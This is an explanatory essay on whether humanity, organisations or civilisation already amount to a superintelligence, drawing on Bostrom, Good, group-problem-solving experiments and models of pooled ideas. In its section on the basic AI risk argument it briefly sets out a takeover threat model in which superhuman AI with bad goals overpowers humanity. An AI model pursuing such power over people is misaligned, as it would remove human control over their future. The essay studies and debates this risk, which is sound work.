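# Is humanity already a superintelligence, and what would that mean for the danger of AI?

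## What does it mean to call humanity a superintelligence?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. People usually use the word for a future machine, but some writers apply it to things that already exist, such as a large corporation, a state, or human civilisation as a whole. No single person could run an airline or work out from scratch how to make an antibiotic, but large groups of people do both. If that amounts to superintelligence, then people have long lived alongside and inside superintelligences, which should affect how much we fear the artificial kind. Writers disagree about how, partly because they use the word in different senses.

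### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early and much-quoted definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), describing a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The term now means a feedback loop in which a system's improvements to its own intelligence speed up further improvement.

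Good compared his machine with one man at a time, but designing a computer takes many people. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) put the number of engineers behind a new chip at about 400 and the cost of a modern chip factory at more than $2 billion. A machine that outperformed each of those engineers might still not outperform all of them together, unless it also worked much faster or ran in many copies. So even in Good's founding argument, it matters whether the machine is compared with a person or an organisation.

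In 1998, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outclasses the best human brains in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. It could run on a computer, a network or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, and because they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

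In his 2014 book on the subject, Bostrom no longer ruled out groups as superintelligences. He distinguished three ways in which an intellect could be superintelligent.

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do everything a human mind can, but several orders of magnitude faster. His example is a human brain copied into software and run at ten thousand times its natural speed, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

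A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A hamburger chain is a simple example of collective work, though it falls far short of that standard. Its thousands of restaurants have different staff, and hardly anyone needs to know what happens in the others. They can work this way because the job divides into parts that people can do side by side and check separately. Extra people help less when a job can't be divided like that. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a group reading Bostrom's book together, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once would do only a bit better than one.

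Quality superintelligence is the hardest kind to picture, because it means having thoughts that humans cannot in practice reach, however many people try or however long they take. Similarly, a dog that watched its owner fill in a tax return every year would never understand what a tax return is, and more years or more dogs would not help. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine a mind at least as far above people as people are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

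### Where Bostrom draws the line

Bostrom does not count modern humanity as a collective superintelligence, although it looks like an obvious case and readers of the book have often taken it for one. He sets the bar by the performance of the early twenty-first century, so a collective superintelligence has to vastly outperform every collective that exists now. Modern humanity cannot vastly outperform itself, so his definition excludes it regardless of its abilities.

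Whether humanity counts as a superintelligence depends on the baseline. Bostrom notes that world population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, which ended about twelve thousand years ago, and that for this reason alone present-day humanity might be approaching superintelligence by the standards of that time. Spoken language, and perhaps cities, writing and printing, may each have given a boost so large that a similar one now would make humanity a superintelligence by today's standards. He rules out smaller gains, such as a 50 per cent increase in population or a teaching method that fitted six hours of school into four. A planet he calls MegaEarth, with today's technology and a million times today's population, would qualify. If one scientist of Einstein's calibre appears for every ten billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

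Bostrom's threshold for superintelligence rises over time, which makes it an odd basis for an argument. If something momentous happens when a machine reaches a certain level of ability, we would expect something similar when an organisation reaches that level, in any century, and a moving threshold cannot mark a fixed level. The best defence of Bostrom's choice is that danger depends on the gap between a system and everyone else at the time, which a relative measure captures. That seems right, but it also means that the claim "humanity is not a superintelligence", in Bostrom's sense, depends on his choice of baseline. Someone who uses a single human being as the baseline can disagree without disputing any fact.

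Bostrom's definition does answer one common objection, that humanity can't be very intelligent because it fights pointless wars and ruins its own environment. He distinguishes intelligence from wisdom, which he describes as getting the important things approximately right. He imagines an organisation that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology but takes no proper precautions against existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential). It grows explosively for a while and then collapses. If it was capable enough before the collapse, it was still a superintelligence. Human folly is therefore weaker evidence against calling humanity a superintelligence than it first appears.

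### Three readings of the claim

"Humans are a superintelligence" can mean at least three things, depending on who stands on each side of the comparison.

One reading compares a single human being with other animals. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book of the same name, attributed humanity's dominance to the ingenuity of its brains, since its muscles and teeth are nothing special. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reports that he also likes to compare people with gorillas, which are fellow primates but are close to extinction while humans dominate the planet. On this reading, humans are superior mostly in the quality of their intelligence. Bostrom grants that technological civilisation would be impossible without humanity's huge advantage in collective intelligence, the ability of a group to solve problems by combining its members' work.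 But he adds that many distinctively human abilities are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, and that ants lack these abilities despite living in large, orderly societies.

Another reading compares an organisation with one human. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a hospital, which can perform more kinds of procedure and treat more kinds of illness than any one of its staff. The usual objection is that such abilities are narrow. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, an early research group on AI risk, raised this objection when someone asked him about organisations. He said they beat the median human at drilling oil wells but are not usually the best at music, proving theorems or writing novels. His questioner answered that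 only the skills relevant to an organisation's own goals should count. That rule is too permissive, because it would make a chess program a superintelligence and the definition would no longer require general ability.

Organisations are also slow. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a branch of Target, the American retail chain. An employee can react as quickly as anyone else could, but the company adds no new thinking. It contributes only the procedures and incentives that its managers worked out over months or years.

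The third reading compares the whole of civilisation with one human, and Muehlhauser's objection is much weaker here. Civilisation includes the composers, mathematicians and novelists. Its finished work in any field can hardly be worse than one person's, because that person's best work is already part of the total. The other half of Bostrom's 1998 complaint, that such a thing is not an intellect, does weaken this reading. Civilisation has no single point of view, and nobody can ask it a question.

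It is unclear how much that matters. Good (1962) thought that if several machines communicated tightly enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether they were one machine or several. Bostrom similarly suggests in his book that a loosely connected group of people could gradually become a single mind as its members communicated and coordinated better. If unity comes in degrees, present-day civilisation has a little. Billions of people exchange information through speech and text, but at a tiny fraction of the rate at which the parts of one brain do, and they want different things.

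Each reading supports different conclusions. The fate of the gorillas is relevant to the first, and it involves a gap in quality that nobody has shown to exist between a company and its staff. Experience with regulating companies is relevant to the second, but we can infer little from it about what happens when the more intelligent party is a different species. An argument that takes its premise from one reading and its conclusion from another is missing the step that connects them.

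### The basic argument for AI risk

Those who draw lessons from the claim are mostly disputing a particular argument for worrying about AI. The argument depends on the idea of alignment. An AI system is aligned when its goals fit the interests of the people it affects, and misaligned when its goals conflict with those interests. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the argument in order to list its gaps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The argument has three steps.

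1. If people build superhuman AI systems, those systems will probably have goals.
2. Those goals will probably be bad for humans.
3. Such systems will be capable enough to overpower humanity and take control of the future.

Grace lists three reasons people give for the first step. Systems that pursue goals are useful, so people can make money by building them. Machine learning may produce them even when nobody intends it. And according to "coherence arguments", a system with some tendency to pursue goals will tend to pursue them more strongly over time.

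All three steps have to hold for the conclusion to follow. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a point-by-point reply to her objections, rates every step as likely but says that losing any one of them would change the overall verdict. Human organisations are interesting evidence here because they are more capable than a person in some respects, they arguably pursue goals, and those goals arguably differ from what most people want. If they satisfy the conditions of the argument and catastrophe has not followed, either a step is weaker than it looks or organisations differ from AI in some way that the three steps leave out.

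### How the claim developed

The comparison circulated on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, well before it reached economists. One early post, *The UFAI among us*, took its title from the forum's abbreviation for "unfriendly AI", a system whose values are at odds with humanity's. The post imagined an AI that used people as components, then told readers that they probably already belonged to one, a corporation. It called corporations poor designs, good at passing information down a hierarchy but bad at passing it up. In the comments, the poster admitted choosing the term "UFAI" more for emotional impact than for accuracy. Other readers asked why governments and religions should not count too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading voice on the forum and an early proponent of the worry about AI, remarked that people who called corporations superintelligences seldom said the same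 of large organisations they liked better.

At the end of 2012 someone on the forum made the argument more systematically. They argued that organisations, which economists already model as having preferences, are very good at getting what they want. Organisations also spend money on getting better at it, by hiring analysts, buying computing power and funding AI research. On this view they are already in the loop that Good described, so we should worry about the organisations that exist now rather than a machine that may come later. Soon afterwards Vassar (2013), in *Authoritarian Submission*, a short piece for the website Edge, accepted that the people who feared machine intelligence might be right, but thought that other kinds of "inhuman intelligence" already had a track record worth worrying about.

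AI Impacts later turned the comparison into a research agenda, asking whether any human organisation has the features that are supposed to lead to an intelligence explosion, and whether controlling an institution resembles aligning a powerful AI. It also notes limits to the analogy, since a fence can confine people but not software, and nobody can take a human apart into separate cognitive modules and recombine them. A comment on its page sets out Yudkowsky's criteria of efficiency, which corporations fail because outsiders can see their mistakes.

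The claim reached a wider public when the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued on BuzzFeed that the real danger to civilisation was runaway capitalism. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted that capitalism and a future AI might both pursue one goal relentlessly, but thought this made them two of a larger class of non-human optimisers that also includes evolution and electoral politics.

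Grace's 2022 essay then used corporations as a reason to doubt the basic argument for AI risk, but her readers drew other conclusions from the comparison. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a forum post, quotes her passage on the large, power-seeking systems that people already live with and suggests that someone terrified of AI might find those systems almost as frightening. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that she picked the wrong organisations, since the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. In 2025 and 2026 the economists Brad DeLong and Glen Weyl, the sociologist James Evans and others revived the comparison. Weyl was interested mainly in what it implies for governing AI.

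People draw four inferences from the claim that humanity is a superintelligence. Some conclude that AI is less alarming than many fear, since humans already live with superhuman systems and have kept them more or less under control. Others hold that institutions are the real danger, and that talk of future machines distracts from the harm that corporations and states do now. A third group looks to institutions for guidance on governing AI, because law, competition and constitutions already restrain agents more capable than any individual. A fourth takes the human precedent as a warning, because other species lost control of their future when humans became far more intelligent than they were.

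## How much smarter is a group than its members?

All four inferences depend on the idea that a group can think far better than any of its members. Psychologists have compared groups with individuals since at least the 1920s. Groups usually beat their average member but beat their best member much less often. The size of the advantage depends on how the task lets people combine their work.

### Ways of combining minds

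The simplest gain comes from working in parallel. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, as AI Impacts points out, although no patient gets better therapy as a result.

A group whose members specialise gains skills as well as labour. Even making a pencil takes many processes, and one person would need a very long time to learn the skills for all of them. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, gives the example of SpaceX, which can design a better rocket than any engineer could alone because different people handle the engines, the aerodynamics, the structure and the electronics. In his view this makes a company superhumanly broad but not superhumanly deep, since its work on engines is only as good as its engine experts. This slightly understates what specialisation does for depth, because someone who never has to learn electronics can spend thirty years on engines,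 and can teach a newcomer in months what took years to discover. Even so, the company's expertise in each part is no deeper than a human can reach.

Groups can also average their members' estimates. In a 1924 experiment that AI Impacts summarises, Gordon asked people to judge the weight of an object. A group's average guess was more accurate than individual guesses, and larger groups did better. Averaging works because random errors tend to cancel. If people err independently and each person's error has a typical size (standard deviation) of σ, the average of n guesses has a typical error of σ/√n, so averaging a hundred guesses cuts the error tenfold.

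Averaging does not cancel errors that people share. If each person's typical error is σ and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, the average of n people's estimates has a typical error of σ√(r + (1 − r)/n), which never falls below σ√r. At r = 0.25, averaging can at most halve the typical error, however large the group, and a hundred people already come close to that limit.

The remaining mechanisms are catching one another's mistakes and choosing the best of many ideas. Both need people to judge each other's suggestions, and experiments on this have had more mixed results.

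### Groups against individuals in the laboratory

For decades, social scientists who thought groups were better than individuals at solving problems cited an experiment that Shaw published in 1932. She divided a social psychology class into five groups of four and 21 students who worked alone, and gave them all the same three puzzles. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries. The groups succeeded in 8 of their 15 attempts, or 53 per cent, and the individuals in 5 of 63, or 7.9 per cent.

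Those percentages overstate the groups' advantage, because every group attempt took the time of four people. The 20 students in groups produced eight solutions, compared with five from the 21 students who worked alone.

In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) asked how much of the gap would appear even if group members did not help each other. In their model, a group succeeds whenever at least one member could have solved the puzzle alone. If an individual's chance of success is p, a group of k people has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^k. In a puzzle about jealous husbands crossing a river, 3 of the 21 individuals succeeded, so the formula predicts that 46 per cent of groups of four would succeed. Three of the five groups did (60 per cent), and with so few groups the difference could easily be chance. The result was similar for a puzzle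 about moving discs, where the formula predicts 33 per cent and the actual figure was 40 per cent.

No individual solved the missionaries puzzle, so the formula predicts that no group would, but three of the five groups did. Lorge and Solomon proposed that such puzzles have stages. If one member can do the first stage and another the second, together they can solve a puzzle that neither could solve alone. For the husbands puzzle, they supposed that 15 per cent of people could do both stages, 15 per cent only the first, 15 per cent only the second, and the rest neither. Groups of four would then succeed 61 per cent of the time, almost exactly as observed. They chose those percentages to match the data, so the calculation shows only that pooled ability could explain Shaw's result.

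Shaw herself credited the way people interacted. In the husbands puzzle, 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, and no group did. On two later problems, according to AI Impacts, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them. It makes sense that people see the flaws in someone else's idea more readily than in their own. But nobody solved those two problems, so although rejecting wrong suggestions ought to help, it didn't lead to an answer there. Error correction is also compatible with Lorge and Solomon's account, since the member who can see the right first move can also veto the wrong ones.

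Adding more people to a group soon stopped helping. In 1952 Taylor and Faust had individuals, pairs and groups of four play a version of Twenty Questions. Groups of both sizes beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. *Three-person groups best for problem-solving* (Jarrett, 2006) describes a larger experiment by Patrick Laughlin and colleagues, in which 760 students tried to work out which ten letters stood for which ten numbers in as few trials as possible. Scientific American reported that groups of three, four and five beat even the best of an equal number of people working separately. Pairs only matched two people working separately, and groups of five did no better than groups of three.

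Code-breaking suits groups unusually well. In *The Task Space*, published in 2026, Xinlan Emily Hu, Duncan Watts and colleagues tested 1,231 people on 20 tasks chosen to be as varied as possible. The participants worked alone, in threes or in sixes, and did each task at three levels of difficulty. The researchers compared each group with an equal number of people who had worked alone. The groups did better than a randomly chosen one of those people in 19 of the 20 tasks, but better than the best of them in only 5 tasks, and in 26 per cent of the combinations of task, difficulty and group size. The groups' performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60 per cent better.

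The best predictor of a group's success was whether people could show an answer to be correct. Groups did well at making words from a set of letters, because anyone can check whether a word is real. Writing advertisements takes about as much creativity, but nobody can be sure what will work, and groups did not beat their best member at it. The members spent their time arguing about which advertisement was appealing. Moral dilemmas were among the worst tasks for groups. Groups also did better on work that people could divide into separate parts, but this effect was much weaker.

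Even the successes were modest. Groups asked to think of ways to sort foods into categories produced about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Three people working separately at that person's level would have produced up to three times as many as that person alone. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) describes the same pattern in teams of AI agents, which matched or beat their average member but not their best.

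These experiments probably underrate real organisations, because they mostly put strangers together for short tasks that need no training, which leaves little room for specialisation. A 2015 study by McHaney and colleagues, also in AI Impacts' survey, found that groups whose members had worked together before were better at detecting deception than groups of strangers. Experiments with hundreds of people are rare. One of them, *Does digital collective learning improve with more participants* (2025), compared a group of 274 schoolchildren with groups of 56 and 69. Participants in all three worked in fives on an online platform that spread their answers across the whole group. On one question, the largest group started with the lowest average score and finished with the highest. But there was only one large group, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of its size from the effect of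 which children were in it.

### Does a group have an intelligence of its own?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and bargaining over scarce resources, then played draughts against a computer.

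Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single statistical factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and the next largest for 18 per cent. A group's score on the main factor had a correlation of 0.52 with its performance at draughts. In a second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, the main factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variation. In tests of individual intelligence, the main factor usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent.

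The members' own intelligence seemed to matter surprisingly little. Across both studies, the factor had a correlation of only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with the smartest member's. It was more closely related to how well the members could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes and to how evenly they shared the conversation. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored worse.

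The finding matters for whether it makes sense to call a group intelligent at all, because "superintelligence" would be the wrong kind of word for groups if they had no general ability. But Woolley and colleagues compared groups with other groups, so even a solid general factor wouldn't show that groups are smarter than individuals, let alone by how much.

Other researchers doubt that the factor is solid. Credé and Howardson reanalysed data from several of the early studies and concluded that the evidence was not yet sufficient. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018). By late 2019, Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, but every attempt by independent researchers had failed at least partly. Riedl and colleagues later pooled 22 studies, covering 1,356 groups, and again found one factor accounting for 44 per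 cent of the variation. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro point out in *High-performing teams* (2024) that all 22 studies were the team's own, and that the analysis left out published studies by others, most of which contradicted its result.

Rowe and colleagues tested 85 students in 29 groups. Two factors fitted their results better than one, and the two resembled the familiar division in individual intelligence between accumulated knowledge and the ability to reason about new problems. Twenty-nine groups are very few for choosing between statistical models, so this doesn't settle the matter either. In a review, Graf-Drasch and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a single factor exists only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles. That would fit Hu and colleagues' finding that groups do best where they can check their answers.

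### When the crowd plays chess

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game over the internet against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each of their side's moves, and he won. Miles uses the game to argue that for some tasks, people can't combine their intelligence into anything highly superhuman. He makes the same point about the video game StarCraft, where a team of fairly good players sharing one army will lose to a single excellent player. A company that needed to win at StarCraft would have to hire the best player and let that person play alone.

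A crowd did better in 2025, when more than 143,000 people played Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, and drew after 32 moves (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). The game took six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). Carlsen thought the crowd had played "very, very sound chess", though not very adventurously. *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* (Paul) lists some earlier games. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat about 70,000 people in 2024, and Carlsen beat a team drawn from all of Norway in 2014. Carlsen had also drawn with a crowd in 2002, but he was 11 at the time.

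The crowd drew two of these five games and won none. Holding Carlsen to a draw is far beyond an ordinary player, so the crowd was much better than its average member. It may have had help, since it's hard to stop 143,000 people from consulting chess programs. If it had no such help, its result was about what one very strong grandmaster might hope for. The crowd did no better partly because it chose its moves by vote. If one voter in a thousand sees a brilliant move and the rest prefer a sensible one, the crowd plays the sensible one.

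### The best of many ideas

Miles built a simple model of a group that can always pick out its best idea and use it. Each person has one idea, and the quality of these ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so most fall between 80 and 120.

The expected quality of that idea is 100 + 20m(n), where m(n) is the expected largest value among n random draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. m is about 0.56 for two people, 2.5 for a hundred, 3.2 for a thousand, and 6.4 for eight billion. It grows very slowly and never exceeds the square root of twice the natural logarithm of n. The middle column of the table gives the results.

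| People | Expected best idea, if ideas are independent | Expected best idea, if ideas have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 108 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 |
| 8 billion | 228 | 191 |

In his video, Miles gives lower figures of about 107 for two people, 125 for a hundred and 135 for a thousand. Those fit a standard deviation nearer 10 than the 20 he states. The mistake makes groups look weaker than his model implies, but the curve still flattens as groups grow. With a standard deviation of 20, going from one person to a hundred adds 50 points, and going from a hundred to a thousand adds only 15. Even MegaEarth, Bostrom's imagined planet with a million times today's population, would reach only about 265.

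Miles concludes that a thousand people who pooled their ideas like this would be superintelligent in a limited way. They would routinely have ideas that one person almost never has. But every idea would still come from one of them, so the group could never have an idea that no human could think of. On this model, groups don't gain quality superintelligence at any size. The model describes a brainstorm better than a civilisation, because it leaves out people building on one another's ideas, which is how most difficult inventions come about.

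In other respects it is too generous. People who went to the same schools and read the same books tend to have similar ideas. We can allow for this by splitting each idea's quality into a part that everyone shares and a part that is the person's own. If the quality of any two people's ideas has a correlation of r, the shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variance. The shared part raises or lowers all the ideas together, so choosing the best one gains only from the individual part, which has a standard deviation of 20√(1 − r). The expected best is therefore 100 + 20√(1 − r)m(n). At r = 0.5, a hundred people reach about 135 instead of 150, the same as about 16 people with independent ideas.

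People who can see one another's work may also become more alike. In *Copy or collaborate*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) modelled networked groups solving a hard problem. When members used their connections only to copy whoever was doing better, the group often did worse than the same people would have done separately.

Miles's other correction is that the group has to recognise its best idea. We can add this to the model by supposing that the group picks the idea it judges best, and that its judgements have a correlation of q with the ideas' true quality. The expected quality of the chosen idea is then 100 + 20q·m(n). With perfect judgement, a hundred people reach 150. At q = 0.5 they reach 125, and at q = 0 their choice is no better than random. It is very hard to make up for poor judgement by adding people. Eight billion people with q = 0.5 would choose an idea of about 164, slightly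 worse than a thousand people with perfect judgement.

Human judgement could lead a group to reject some good ideas. In 2016 the AI system AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in one game looked like a mistake to an expert commentator. That move more or less won the game. Miles argues that a company playing Go would never have made it, because even if an employee had suggested it, the people in charge would have turned it down. A company can sometimes test an idea it can't judge, but this may be expensive. Anyone can tell that a rocket design is bad once the rocket has exploded, but spotting the problem in the blueprints takes nearly as much skill as designing a good rocket.

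This helps explain the results of Hu and colleagues. Having many ideas helps with both making words and writing advertisements, but a group can reliably tell which ideas are good only when making words. Companies face both kinds of problem, and choosing a strategy is much more like writing an advertisement.

### More work, but not faster answers

Large organisations have a clearer advantage in the amount of work they can do. Engineers distinguish throughput, how much a system gets done in a given time, from latency, how long it takes to deal with any one thing. Miles compares sending a large file over an old dial-up connection with posting a disk. Over dial-up, the first bit arrives almost at once but the whole file takes a very long time, while the disk takes days to arrive but brings everything with it. Organisations are like the disk in that they can get through far more thinking in a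 year than a person could in a lifetime, but may need weeks to answer a simple question. Miles believes this slowness is a large part of why governments can keep corporations under control.

How much time extra workers save depends on how much of the job has to happen in sequence. Ten people can add up a long list of numbers by taking a tenth each, but they can't divide up a simulation in which every step starts from the result of the one before. Most real jobs contain some of both, and Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, covers these cases. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence and n workers divide the rest equally, they finish 1/(s + (1 − s)/n) times as fast as one worker.

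Suppose a tenth of a job must be done in sequence. Ten workers finish the job 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand finish it 9.9 times as fast. No number of workers can finish the job more than ten times as fast, because the sequential tenth takes just as long however many there are. These figures also assume that the workers never need to talk to each other. Ten people form 45 pairs who might have to coordinate, and a hundred form 4,950.

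Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. But large organisations often use their extra people to take on larger jobs, with more parts that people can do at the same time, so adding people helps more. For example, a state can run a census that no small team could attempt.

A speed superintelligence would avoid the limit, since it would do the sequential part faster too. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, infers that a fast mind could do anything a comparable group of ordinary minds could do, at least as well. The guide allows for one possible exception, because people in a group bring different knowledge and approaches, but adds that a fast mind could try different approaches one after another. If that's right, we can learn little about living with fast machines from evidence that people can live safely with slow organisations.

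### More scientists, less progress from each

Science is perhaps the best large-scale test of what happens when more minds work on a problem. Scientists specialise, check one another's results and publish their best ideas for everyone to use. Progress has continued as the number of scientists has grown enormously, but the rate of progress has not grown in proportion.

For decades, engineers doubled the number of components on a computer chip about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimates that each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each doubling adds as many components as all the earlier ones put together, so researchers who keep up a steady rate of doubling are adding more and more components. But if doubling the number of researchers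 always doubled the growth rate, chips would have improved far faster than they did.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* made a much stronger claim. Using four lists of important advances in science and technology, they calculated that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists rose by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. Such lists are a poor guide to the total, though, because a list of the hundred greatest discoveries contains a hundred however many people are doing science. Another commenter noted that people tend to count headline discoveries and miss the many layers of work beneath them, which have grown deeper over time.

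The commenter with the four lists blamed poor organisation, arguing that scientists can read only so many papers, so most new work goes unnoticed however good it is. The commenter pointed to citation studies as evidence that papers attract citations almost entirely because they already have many, rather than because they are good. On this view, a thousand modern Einsteins might exist, most of them unknown to the scientific community, and fixing the way science works could speed it up dramatically.

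Others in the discussion thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One said that nobody can invent general relativity twice. A researcher who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, described this happening within a few years. The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, involved little more than laying a sheet on a surface, attaching a few wires and taking measurements at low temperature. Not long afterwards, a publishable experiment required sandwiching boron nitride between large, flawless sheets of graphene, placing wires at exact points, and destroying the surface underneath without damaging the rest.

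The same researcher had a good argument against blaming organisation alone. If extra scientists added nothing, the world could cut science back to its size in the 1700s and lose no progress, which is very hard to believe. Both explanations may still be partly true. As another participant admitted, either one would lead us to expect falling output per scientist, so we can't tell from the overall figures which matters more.

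The two explanations have different consequences for AI. If the easy discoveries are gone, AI systems will face the same harder problems as human scientists, and adding more systems will also bring diminishing returns. If the problem is that scientists can't keep up with one another's work, AI systems may largely avoid it, because they could copy knowledge directly to one another.

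## Does civilisation meet the tests for superintelligence?

Falling output per scientist suggests that civilisation is finding it harder to improve, but it doesn't measure how capable civilisation already is. The economist Brad DeLong thinks it became a superintelligence long ago. In his 2025 lecture outline *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him*, he wrote that people don't need to build one because "We have it. It is us."

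### The case for yes

DeLong calls this superintelligence "anthology intelligence". He means the knowledge people have pooled across the planet and passed down through generations, together with the people who use and add to it. He draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that a human alone is not much better than other apes at solving unfamiliar problems. Henrich credits our success to cumulative culture, the knowledge and skill that each generation inherits and adds to until it exceeds anything one person could invent.

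*Enlarging the Bounds of Human Empire* (DeLong, 2026) illustrates this with *Naked and Afraid*, a television series that leaves two people in a wilderness with one tool each. Melissa Miller, a wilderness survival expert, spent 21 days in the Ecuadorian Amazon with a fishing line and a partner who had a knife. She lost 17 pounds, and her partner, a former US Army Ranger, lost 32. DeLong estimates that she would have lost only about nine if she had sat still and eaten nothing. Yet people with the same kind of brain have lived in the Amazon for thousands of years, because they inherited knowledge of how to survive there and had others to help them.

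The example shows how little people can do without the right culture, which is not quite the same as showing how much a culture can do. It also complicates the comparison, because anyone we might compare with civilisation has already learned a language and probably spent years at school, and so already benefits from part of civilisation. The gap between civilisation and a person who grew up without any culture would be vast, but it is much smaller for an engineer with a good library.

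Treating stored knowledge as an intelligence is also a problem. In the slides *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, for whom intelligence belongs to an individual and dies with its owner, while "intellect" is its stored and shared form. The alphabet took many acts of intelligence to create, and afterwards anyone could use it without repeating them. DeLong, who republished the slides with enthusiasm, takes them as support for his view, and dates the anthology intelligence in its full form to the arrival of writing around 3000 BC. But in Barzun's terms the written record is intellect. It contains the answers to a huge number of old problems, but it can help with a new one only when somebody reads it. The superintelligence, if there is one, has to include the living readers, and its ability depends on how well they find and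 combine what they need.

In *The other superintelligence*, Thomas DeWitt similarly argues that any sensible account of what makes something an intelligent agent will also cover groups of people. A country has complex goals that no citizen knows in full, it acts on the world, and no individual can stop it. It also controls its members through laws and social norms. DeWitt concludes that human groups already have all the key properties that people fear in a future AI.

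Requiring an agent to have a single, consistent set of preferences would exclude individual people as well as countries. In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, Yudkowsky concedes that people don't have such preferences. DeWitt therefore seems right that a collective can be an agent. His argument that countries are more intelligent than any individual because they consist of many individuals is weaker, since groups in experiments have usually failed to beat their best member. We need tests of ability to decide whether a collective agent is also a superintelligence.

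### Breadth and speed

The most detailed tests are in Arbital's pages on AI, most of which Yudkowsky wrote. *Advanced agent properties* lists abilities that would make an AI powerful enough to worry about. *Superintelligent* sets the highest standard. In every kind of mental task, a superintelligence must either beat all humans by a wide margin or perform perfectly, which is the best anyone can do in a game like noughts and crosses. This is stricter than Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in virtually all domains.

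Yudkowsky grants that corporations are strongly superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. On work that can't be divided up, he puts corporations somewhere between below-average and very good humans. In 2010 a company the size of Microsoft would have lost to the world champion at Go because, as in Miles's StarCraft example, it could hardly have played better than its strongest employee.

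Civilisation does better on breadth because, as AI Impacts points out, it includes the most proficient human at every task. That guarantees it at least a tie with the best individual, but Yudkowsky's standard requires a clear win. Civilisation wins clearly only where people can divide the work or build on what others did earlier, which covers most of science, medicine and engineering but not games such as Go.

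Neither a corporation nor civilisation passes the test of speed. AISafety.info notes that no matter how many people work together, they will never program an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move.

It makes more sense to test people together with their institutions and written records, and to leave out machines that do the thinking for them, such as chess programs that play superbly in a second. If those programs counted as part of civilisation, so would a superintelligent AI. Humanity would then become a superintelligence on the day somebody built one, and the claim would no longer be about people.

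### Ten thousand physicists

The hardest test is quality, which means having thoughts beyond human reach. Like Miles, AISafety.info argues that adding people to a group doesn't give it this ability. Ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, because he was thinking at a qualitatively higher level.

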